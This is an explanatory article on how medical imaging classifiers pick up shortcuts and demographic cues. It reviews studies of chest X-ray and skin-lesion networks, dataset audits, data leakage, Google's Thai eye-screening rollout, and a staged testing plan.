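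Newer networks also commonly encode patient demographics. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUCs of 1.00 for sex and 0.78 for race from a network pretrained on chest X-rays, and 0.98 and 0.76 from one pretrained on general images. Some of the apparent race signal may come from how staff took the X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier research that found the X-ray beam's direction contributes substantially to race prediction.

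*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* goes further, attributing networks' unequal performance across demographic groups to their encoding of demographic attributes. It found both in networks for X-rays, eye images and skin images. Testing that explanation requires changing the encoding and measuring whether the inequality changes too.

### Shortcut testing, step by step

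Brown and colleagues gave each network two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, that shared internal features. During training, the age output's errors also adjusted the shared weights, and the researchers multiplied these adjustments by a chosen number. A positive number made the features carry more information about age, and zero left an ordinary disease network. A negative number reversed the adjustments, making age harder to recover from the features.

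They trained five networks with each of 25 different numbers, starting from different random settings, for a total of 125 networks. They then froze each network's features, trained a new age probe on them and recorded the probe's average error.

Next, they measured how unequal each network's error rates were, using a fairness measure called separation. They fitted one curve to the patients with the disease and another to those without it:

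log odds of being flagged, if ill = c₁ + β₁ × age

log odds of being flagged, if not ill = c₀ + β₀ × age

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A separation of 0 means that neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. The measure can miss other patterns, such as a network that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients. If the separation is s, the odds change by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age. Brown and colleagues describe a separation of 0.0384 as a 47% disparity in performance per decade, but the 47% is a change in odds. If a network caught 80% of ill patients aged 50, a 47% rise in odds would mean catching about 85% of those aged 60.

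Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between age error and separation across the networks with an AUC of at least 0.8. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If age encoding causes unequal performance, networks that encode age more strongly should have higher separation.

### What the 125 networks showed

Brown and colleagues first tested networks that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used the original NIH data, a version they biased by dropping many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a version balanced by age. They also tested networks that detect enlarged hearts in Stanford's X-rays and acne in skin photographs.

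| Task | Attribute | Age gap between people with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | Close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | – | 0.469 | < 0.001 |

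Higher values of both fairness measures mean greater inequality, but the age and race correlations have opposite signs because the researchers measured encoding differently. For age, they used the error in predicting age, which falls as encoding gets stronger, so a negative correlation means that stronger encoding goes with more unequal performance. For race, they used the probe's AUC, which rises with stronger encoding, so the same relationship gives a positive correlation.

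As in the photoacoustic experiments, the effusion networks relied more on the cue when the training data made it useful. These results are also the clearest evidence that we can learn little about a network's fairness just from what it encodes. Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384 with biased data. Both groups encoded age about equally well, but only the networks trained on balanced data had almost equal error rates across ages.

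Before any change to the encoding, the acne networks encoded age strongly and had large differences in performance by age. Their separation was 0.058 to 0.076, higher than in the biased X-ray networks. But changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness, so Brown and colleagues suggest looking for other causes. For example, a condition may look different in some groups, or the labels may be less accurate for them.

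That conclusion is less secure than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The correlations for acne (−0.177) and the original effusion data (−0.224) are similar, and judging from the p-values, each analysis included about 100 networks. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.36 to 0.02 for acne and −0.40 to −0.04 for effusion. The acne networks could therefore still be using a weak age shortcut.

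Reversing the age adjustments can also remove useful signs of disease, since some features may carry information about both age and disease. Overall performance fell somewhat when the researchers reduced age encoding in the effusion networks. This weaker performance could explain part of the change in fairness, although excluding networks with an AUC below 0.8 limits this problem.

### When does using age count as a shortcut?

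Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. This definition allows legitimate uses of age, but it leaves developers to decide what "considerably" means.

Suppose a disease affects half of older patients and a tenth of younger ones, and the two groups are the same size. Reading the X-ray gives the right answer for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, whatever their age. A classifier that flags every patient with a positive reading is 80% accurate in both groups. A second classifier also uses age, and flags a patient only if the disease is more likely than not. It still flags older patients with a positive reading, because 80% of them are ill. It flags no younger patients, because only 31% of those with a positive reading are ill. Overall accuracy rises to 85%, but the second classifier misses every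 younger patient with the disease.

The second classifier uses the true disease rates, so its use of age is not spurious in the narrower sense. It has a shortcut under the new definition only if a gain of five percentage points counts as considerable. Doctors might reasonably reject the classifier either way.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut under this definition also depends on where developers measure performance. In the invented hospital example, adding the marker to the signs of disease raised the AUC from 0.80 to about 0.95 at the first hospital. A developer who tested only there could call this a considerable improvement and conclude that the marker was not a shortcut.

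Error rates can also differ between groups when a classifier separates ill from healthy patients equally well in every group. If its scores are generally higher for one group, a shared cut-off will flag more of that group's ill patients and more of its healthy ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two US hospitals. At the one in Boston, false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. AUC did not differ significantly by race for any classifier at either hospital, though the Boston test would typically have missed differences smaller than about 0.08.

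The same pattern appeared with features from a network with random weights, so pretraining had not created the gap. The final classifier could still have used race, because even random features carry some information about it. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Shortcut testing partly avoids this problem, because a gap that stays the same at every level of encoding produces no correlation between encoding and the gap.

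### The cost of 125 networks

Shortcut testing requires training 125 networks for one disease and one attribute, and testing the three versions of the effusion data took three times as many. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark by Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens, gives training times for a much smaller network on Stanford's X-rays. Ordinary training took 6 minutes on one graphics processor, and training with a reversed signal took 19. At those speeds, training 125 networks would take between 13 and 40 hours, which is manageable, but larger networks could need much more computing time.

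Training fewer networks saves time but makes a weak effect harder to detect, while training more can make even a trivial effect statistically significant. A p-value therefore does not measure how much harm a shortcut causes. Brown and colleagues say their method tests only whether a shortcut is present, not how strong it is. They also warn that the result is unreliable if the 125 networks do not cover a wide range of encoding strengths, or if some patient groups are too small to measure fairness accurately. The networks have another use, because some of those trained to detect enlarged hearts were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

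Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a cheaper test that leaves the network unchanged. They took features from six pretrained networks for 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For each attribute, they predicted the features from the attribute with a linear formula and subtracted the prediction. They then trained a new disease classifier on what remained and measured

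dependence = AUC with the original features − AUC with the remaining features

The probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered disease AUC by less than 0.001. They recovered race with an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered disease AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUC of 0.774, yet removing it lowered disease AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes. Removing age lowered disease AUC by 0.012. The drop was generally larger for attributes more strongly linked to the disease labels, as one would expect if classifiers use whatever helps with the task.

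Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier each time, so a small drop shows only that a classifier can do without the attribute. The original may still have used it. The subtraction also removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97. Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered disease AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the performance gaps between sexes or age groups.

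### Thirteen detectors and their disagreements

No single method covers every way a network might store an attribute. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package that combines more than 20 detection methods. They tested 13 that need only a network's features and some labels. The table shows how many of seven networks each method flagged on 2,000 Stanford X-rays.

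| Method | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by similarity and errors | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Probing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency analysis of the features | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Comparing error rates between groups | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Comparing groups that combine attributes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Three methods that also flag random data | 7 each | 7 each | 7 each |
| Five other methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting how many methods agree can overstate the evidence. Three methods always flagged a difference between groups in artificial data where none had been planted, so Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving them out. Of the remaining ten methods, three to five flag sex, three or four flag age, and three or four flag race. Frequency analysis may also need to be left out, because it always raised a false alarm on artificial data with 512 features per image, and at least one of the X-ray networks produces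 768.

Cajas and colleagues suggest that the probes missed race because the networks encode it in a complex, nonlinear way. But Kim and colleagues' linear probes distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.90, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The small sample or the fixed threshold for raising an alarm may be a better explanation. Within each network, the methods also gave identical findings for age and race, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to reducing every result to a yes or no.

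Agreement between methods was more useful on artificial data with a known difference between two groups. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree produced no false alarms and found moderate differences, but missed small ones. Because the difference was planted only in the features, this test shows that the package can detect encoding. The package defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features after accounting for the diagnosis. By that definition, even Glocker and colleagues' untrained network might have a shortcut. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that a positive result does not show that a model relies on the attribute, and they recommend further investigation.

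### Separating sex from signs of disease

Müller and Berens compared ways of keeping a known confounder out of the features a network uses for diagnosis. They selected Stanford X-rays so that 95% of the training images paired effusion with one sex and its absence with the other. Each network reduced an image to four numbers, two for predicting effusion and two for predicting sex.

Some methods penalised any statistical dependence between the two pairs during training. If z₁ is the pair for effusion and z₂ the pair for sex, training minimised

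prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures dependence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version of D, distance correlation, measures whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another estimates mutual information, the amount that one pair reveals about the other. Rebalancing is simpler and repeats images of the rare combinations until sex no longer predicts effusion.

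The researchers tested the networks on balanced data and on data in which the link between sex and effusion was reversed. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the effusion pair, compared with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Method | Effusion AUC, balanced | Effusion AUC, reversed | Sex recovered from the effusion pair | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
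| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Reversed training signal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

The method with a reversed signal used one set of features instead of two pairs, so its 69% refers to that set. With rebalancing, the network kept almost as much information about sex (67%), but its AUC on the reversed data was 0.20 higher. Two networks can therefore encode a confounder about equally well but depend on it to very different degrees.

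Adding distance correlation to rebalancing removed most of the remaining information about sex, but raised the AUC on the reversed data only from 0.84 to 0.85, well within the variation between training runs. On eye scans with an artificial confounder, adding it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, although the AUC with rebalancing alone varied widely between runs.

The extreme correlation probably made the methods look more useful than they would be on ordinary data. On the eye scans, the methods clearly helped only once the correlation reached about 90%, though several already helped on the chest X-rays at 70% to 85%. The methods also need a label for the confounder on every training image. Müller and Berens controlled only one known confounder at a time, and they caution that a network may switch to another shortcut once training suppresses the first.

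## Skin-lesion photographs: auditing the data before training

Developers can control a confounder only if they know about it. They can look for likely confounders before training by auditing the dataset, which means measuring how each recorded detail, such as the clinic or the year, relates to both the labels and the images. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed an audit called G-AUDIT and applied it to skin-lesion photographs, which contain many possible shortcuts for a network.

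### How clinics leave traces in skin images

Doctors photograph moles and other lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Developers train many skin-cancer classifiers on images published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which combines collections from different clinics. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes one of these collections, which has 10,015 images from four sources.

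| Source | Main device | Images | Melanomas | Diagnoses confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in Queensland | DermLite Fluid or DL3 | 2,259 | 342 (15.1%) | 100% |
| Vienna, old slides | Heine Dermaphot | 439 | 67 (15.3%) | 100% |
| Vienna, main database | DermLite FOTO | 3,363 | 680 (20.2%) | 77.1% |
| Vienna, follow-up programme | MoleMax HD | 3,954 | 24 (0.6%) | 1.2% |

The follow-up programme is for people at high risk of melanoma, who usually return every 6 to 12 months to have their moles photographed. Most of the images show harmless moles. A network that recognised the MoleMax camera could rule out melanoma in almost 40% of the collection and be wrong only 24 times. Based on these counts, a rule that used only the image source would have an AUC of about 0.73 for melanoma.

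Cameras leave recognisable traces. Dermatoscopes darken the corners of an image, and *CAMEO* (2026) notes that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices, so it can reveal which clinic took the image. The Vienna slides needed scanning and colour correction, and the MoleMax images had non-square pixels that the researchers converted. Either process could leave subtler traces.

### Ink and rulers

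Photographs can also show marks that doctors have made on the skin. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They photographed 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles with and without the ink, then gave the images to a classifier approved in Europe as a medical device. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

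| Images | Melanomas caught | Moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. AUC fell much less, because the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles when both had ink beside them. As with edema at Stanford, the failure appeared mainly at the fixed cut-off. Cropped images gave better results than the original images without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by also removing other distractions around the lesion. Comparing images with and without ink therefore measures the effect of ink better. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training data had ink beside them more often than moles did.

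Scale bars can impair a classifier even more. For *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added scale bars of six designs to images of 130 lesions. Without a bar, a commercial classifier wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles. With four of the designs, it flagged between 60 and all 107. The other two designs had no significant effect on false alarms.

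### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT is meant to suggest which cues deserve an intervention test like these. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, give each recorded attribute two scores. The first is utility, which measures how much knowing the attribute helps to predict the label:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label, MI is mutual information and H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone knows the attribute, and H(Y|A) is what remains afterwards. In the invented X-ray example, half the patients have the disease, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether the marker is present reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. With two equally large classes, mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Rubio and colleagues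 used on voice recordings.

Drenkow and colleagues then rescale the result, partly because an attribute with many categories will match the label to some extent by chance. On the new scale, 0 means no link beyond chance and 1 means a perfect match.

Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The researchers divide the data into several parts, train a network to predict the attribute on all but one part, and have it predict the attribute in the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction, Â, from a network that did not train on it. Then

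detectability = MI(A; Â)

on the same rescaled basis. For skin images, they also have to account for the diagnosis. If one year's images were mostly cancers, a network could guess that year whenever it recognised a cancer, even if nothing else in the image gave away its date. The researchers therefore train separate networks on malignant and benign images, so that recognising cancer doesn't help.

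A gap remains in this procedure. A network that learned nothing from the malignant images could still answer with their most common year, and likewise for the benign ones. If those two years differ, the combined predictions will match the true years better than chance. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, used a formula that avoids this by measuring the match within each label:

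MI(A; Â | Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y)

Before rescaling, the gap can add no more to detectability than the attribute's utility, so it matters little when utility is low.

Accounting for the label is wrong when the input causes the label, as when a model predicts death from a patient's measurements. Injury and disease might be unrelated among all patients, but among those who died, a patient without an injury is more likely to have had a serious disease. Looking only at patients with one outcome would create a link that doesn't exist among all patients. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues train on all outcomes together.

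### Why a shortcut needs both

A cue can help a network only if it is related to the label and leaves a trace in the image. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the second condition by assigning an imaginary attribute to skin images, more often to those of malignant lesions, without changing the images themselves. Networks predicted the attribute well above chance, evidently by recognising malignancy. Once the researchers accounted for the label, the predictions contained no measurable information about the attribute.

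They also planted real artifacts, such as noise and JPEG compression, and varied how closely each one followed the label (its utility). They then tested malignancy classifiers on images where the artifact pointed to the wrong answer. The AUC loss grew with utility. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The audit failed to detect the artifact in 4 of 36 combinations, all involving very light compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers.

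### The audit of ISIC 2019

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the ISIC 2019 training set, which has 25,331 images and includes HAM10000. They sorted the diagnoses into malignant and benign and left out images with missing details.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
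| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

These are the figures from the 2025 preprint, and those in the version that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026 may differ.

Year, height and width score highest on both measures, but they may not be three separate risks, since all of them could reflect which clinic and camera an image came from. Skin colour is moderately detectable but has no measurable link with malignancy in these data, so a network would gain little from using it as a shortcut. The data could still be unfair, because a classifier can do worse on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, describes an evaluation that found lower performance on darker skin tones.

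A patient's age is linked to malignancy but hard to infer from the image. The two scores cannot show whether such a link is legitimate medical evidence or an accident of data collection. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts.

A utility of 0.05 is not negligible, even on a scale that runs to 1. In HAM10000, the mutual information between source and melanoma is about 0.07 bits, which gives a utility of roughly 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the rescaling. Yet source alone predicts melanoma with an AUC of 0.73.

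Adjusting for chance also changes the ranking. Networks predicted sex with a higher ordinary F1 score (0.736) than image width (0.510), but sex has only two categories, so guessing does fairly well. Width has many categories, and this F1 score counts rare widths as much as common ones. After adjustment, width is far more detectable than sex.

### Why image size matters after resizing

Before training any network, the researchers resized and cropped every image to 224 × 224 pixels. The network therefore never received each image's original height, but it could usually predict it.

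A network can probably detect an image's original height because height correlates with other properties of the image. All HAM10000 images are 600 × 450 pixels, so an ISIC 2019 image of any other size must come from another collection, with its own cameras, patients and preparation. Dark corners, colour and sharpness can survive resizing, and a network that recognises them can infer the original size. Shrinking a large image and a small one to the same size may also leave different amounts of fine detail. Giving every image the same dimensions therefore does not remove these signs of its origin.

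### Estimating the worst case

To estimate how much accuracy a classifier could lose, which utility and detectability don't measure, Drenkow and colleagues add a synthetic attribute to the images, such as a visible watermark in a fixed position. They start with a mark that matches the label on every image, then flip it on a random share of images to weaken the link. They train a malignancy classifier at each strength and test it twice, once with the same link as in training and once with the mark always indicating the wrong label. The difference in AUC between the two tests is the estimated worst-case loss for an attribute with that utility.

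The loss was about 0.2 at the utilities measured for year and image size. If malignant and benign images were equally common, a utility of 0.05 would mean that the mark agreed with the label on about 63% of images, so even a fairly weak link can substantially reduce performance when it reverses.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the watermark is perfectly visible and few new clinics would completely reverse a link found in the training data. The researchers describe the result as an approximate upper bound, but they vary only one cue at a time, so changing several together could do more harm.

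Skin classifiers lose accuracy on less familiar images. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each diagnosis) of the best algorithm in the ISIC 2019 competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on data designed to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from training caused particular difficulty, so shortcuts can explain at most part of that drop.

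### Cues the audit can miss

G-AUDIT ranks risks in a dataset but does not show whether any model relies on them. Drenkow and colleagues also probed a trained malignancy classifier and recovered the year with an F1 score of 0.981, but a model can encode an attribute without using it, as the chest X-ray studies showed. Developers still need an intervention or subgroup test to determine whether the model uses the attribute. They do not have to repeat the audit for every model, and when they choose a new label, they can reuse the attribute predictions and recalculate the scores.

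The ranking can also understate the risk from a rare cue. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 lesions are malignant, and doctors have put ink beside 100 of these and no benign ones. Every lesion with ink is then malignant, but ink's mutual information with the label is only about 0.02 bits, because 99% of the images have no ink. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, they ranked data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink. Winkler and colleagues' results show how much rulers and ink can still harm an individual diagnosis.

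Unrecorded cues do not appear in the ranking. Rane and colleagues excluded 795 ISIC 2019 images from their experiment because the images contained a microscope-lens artifact, which Drenkow and colleagues did not audit. Coloured patches, which tend to accompany benign lesions, are another unrecorded cue. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a model that proposes visual concepts for sorting images, and on ISIC images it proposed "green circular patch" without any labels for the patches.

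In the same study, the researchers then added a patch to malignant images that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. They used the concepts to filter out images with patches, with a recall of 83.4%, and retrained the classifier's final stage. The error rate fell only to 59.9%, so finding a cue in the data does not guarantee an easy fix.

### What a team has to record

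Drenkow and colleagues had to use year and image size as stand-ins for clinic and camera. This works only if the stand-ins still differ between sources in the dataset. Every image in HAM10000 has the same size, so an audit would find that image height has no utility, even though the sources differ greatly in how many melanomas they contain.

A team therefore needs to record the clinic, exact device and date when staff take each image. The date matters even with a single camera, because its images can change as it ages. The original dimensions and file format are also worth recording, as is any later cropping or colour correction. If a ruler is visible, the record should identify its design, because two of the six designs had no significant effect on the classifier's answers and others ruined them.

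The record should also include how doctors confirmed each diagnosis. In HAM10000, pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from Queensland but only 1.2% of those from the MoleMax programme. If the less certain labels contain more errors, those errors will also be correlated with the camera.

Missing entries need their own category because they can be informative. A measurement can be missing because of a hospital's routine or because of how ill staff thought the patient was. When Drenkow and colleagues audited records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, missing measurements were among the most detectable attributes. The researchers excluded skin images with missing details, so they could not check whether missing entries were informative there too.

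A team can use these records for simpler checks before a full audit. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the test set with the patients for whom the system is intended, and looking for unexpected links between recorded details. For instance, the diagnosis may depend on a patient's age, but the type of slide scanner should not.

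### Finding duplicates and shared patients

Records also help to prevent leakage, which occurs when information from the test set gets into training. If one photograph of a mole is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can score well by memorizing the mole. Leakage is a different flaw from a shortcut, but it also inflates the internal test score.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found that 641 lesions appeared in both the training and test sets of DermaMNIST, a popular small-image version of HAM10000. The 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions, and the dataset's creators had not kept each lesion's images together when splitting them. Researchers can avoid this by assigning all images of a lesion to the same set, as *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for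 Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) did with the same collection.

Lesion numbers can be wrong, so Abhishek and colleagues also searched the images themselves. A program converted each image into a list of numbers and compared all 50 million or so pairs. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs, the researchers inspected by eye those that the records listed as different lesions. They found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion, 5 of them split between the training and test sets. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, which suggests that few remained undiscovered.

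The same search found far more duplicates in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 images from two online atlases. A reviewer confirmed 1,402 of the 1,425 most similar pairs as duplicates. The two images had different diagnoses in 93 of the 1,425 pairs, so looking for duplicates can also expose labelling errors.

Abhishek and colleagues corrected DermaMNIST by moving every lesion that appeared in more than one split into the training set. One network's accuracy then rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, although removing leakage might be expected to lower it. The correction enlarged the training set and changed the test set, so this comparison does not show how much leakage had inflated the original score. To measure that, researchers could keep the test set fixed and retrain the network after removing that set's lesions from the training data.

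Keeping each lesion's images together is not enough when a patient has several lesions, because two moles on the same person may share skin tone, camera and date. A search for similar images may not link the two moles, and only a patient number can link them reliably. ISIC (2020) supplies metadata for a later competition, including patient and lesion numbers for 33,126 images and a list of 425 duplicates.

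Teams should run the same checks on any outside dataset. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports that the 2016, 2017 and 2018 ISIC collections had 706 images in common. A developer who trained on one and tested on another could mistake an internal test for an external one.

Leakage could even distort an audit, because a network might memorize a lesion and predict its year from that. *BCN20000* (2019), which describes another part of ISIC 2019, reports 19,424 images of only 5,583 lesions. Pavlak and colleagues removed repeated images before their audit, but Drenkow and colleagues do not mention doing so or keeping each lesion's images in the same split. Memorization probably explains little of the 0.862 detectability for year, however, because a network that memorized lesions could also have predicted the patient's age, and age had a detectability of only 0.112.

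## Eye screening in Thai clinics: from laboratory test to live use

The checks described so far help developers find out whether a model bases its answers on the right evidence. Even a model that does can cause problems in a clinic, as Google learned when nurses in Thailand tried its eye-screening system. The case is several years old but remains one of the best documented.

Google's system looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reply could take 10 weeks. The system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

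### What happened in the clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The system did not grade photographs below a set quality, because poor images could lead to wrong answers. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

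Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or a free day. Nurses thought some of these visits were unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system ran on remote computers, so a slow connection held up the whole queue. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

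When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede explains that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, and the automatic referrals stopped. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the model. Observation and interviews are good ways to find such problems, but they can't measure how many patients the problems harmed.

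### Accuracy in later studies

Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine Thai clinics used the system on 7,651 patients in a prospective study, screening patients as they arrived instead of using stored images. This was probably the accuracy study that Beede's fieldwork accompanied. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image. Specificity was about 95% for both.

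Brant, Singh and colleagues measured the system's accuracy after it had screened about 600,000 people in India (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). They also collected earlier results, some of which appear in this table.

| Test | What the system had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, stored images (2016) | Disease needing referral | 97.5% | 93.4% |
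| France, stored images (2016) | Disease needing referral | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, stored images (2019) | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thailand, live patients (2022) | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, routine use (2025) | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The rows use different definitions of disease, so small differences between them mean little. The Indian figures may also be slightly too high, because they cover only images that the system accepted and three specialists could agree on. Still, the system was accurate in Thailand at roughly the same time as the clinics were struggling with it.

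### Why these problems were not shortcuts

The main problems in the Thai clinics were missing or late results and the extra steps patients had to take because of them. *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) separates technical validity (accuracy on a dataset) from workflow validity (whether a tool fits the clinic's routine) and clinical validity (whether patients benefit). Slow uploads and needless trips are failures of workflow validity, whereas a shortcut is a failure of technical validity.

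Domain shift partly explains the rejected photographs, since the clinics produced darker and blurrier images than the ones Google had trained on. The quality filter rejected images that the system might have misread. This was probably safer for diagnosis, but it shifted the burden to patients and nurses.

Shortcut checks would have missed all this because they measure only the answers a system gives. A data audit could have found a correlation between camera and disease, and an intervention test could have shown whether the camera affected the grade, but neither measures how many photographs nurses in dim rooms will have to retake. Even the test on stored Thai images could not show how the clinics would cope with rejections. An external test can measure the rejection rate, but only if researchers use unselected images and report every rejection.

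The good results in several countries do not rule out a shortcut either, because all the clinics could share the misleading cue.

### An order for the checks

A new system therefore needs both kinds of testing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on choosing heart drugs, proposes six stages: internal validation, external validation, a silent trial, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and surveillance after release. None of these stages is specifically for detecting shortcuts. The table below adds the earlier checks and starts with the cheaper ones, which need only stored data.

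| Stage | Data and access needed | Who can do it | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | All cases, with clinic, device, date and patient number | Developer, or anyone if the data are public | A suspicious detail predicts the label and the team can neither rebalance the data nor test the model for it, or patients appear in both training and test sets |
| Internal test with simple baselines | Held-out cases and their recorded details, including a matched set | Developer | The model barely beats a rule based on hospital, age or symptoms |
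| Masked-input test | Inputs without the part that should carry the answer, and usually the means to retrain | Developer, or researchers with the data | The score stays high and real signs of disease cannot explain it |
| Intervention test | Edited inputs and a way to run the model | Anyone who can run it | Changing an irrelevant cue changes many answers |
| Subgroup test | Outputs, correct labels and the suspected cue for each case | Anyone with these records | A group falls below the minimum accuracy, and does so again on new cases |
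| External test | Unselected, labelled cases from a source not used in training | Preferably an independent team | Accuracy could plausibly be below the minimum, given the confidence interval |
| Test on local data | Recent, unselected, labelled cases from the site that will use the system | The hospital | Accuracy is too low at the cut-off the site will use, or the system rejects too many cases |
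| Silent trial | Live inputs, a connection to hospital systems, ethics review and later outcomes | Hospital and developer together | Accuracy falls, or delays and missing inputs exceed what staff could handle |
| Limited release | A few sites, with a specialist checking every case | Hospital, with outside observers | Patients come to harm, or referrals exceed the specialists' capacity |
| Monitoring | Rejection and referral rates for all cases, and expert labels for a random sample | Hospital and manufacturer | Performance falls below the agreed limit: suspend use until the team finds the cause |

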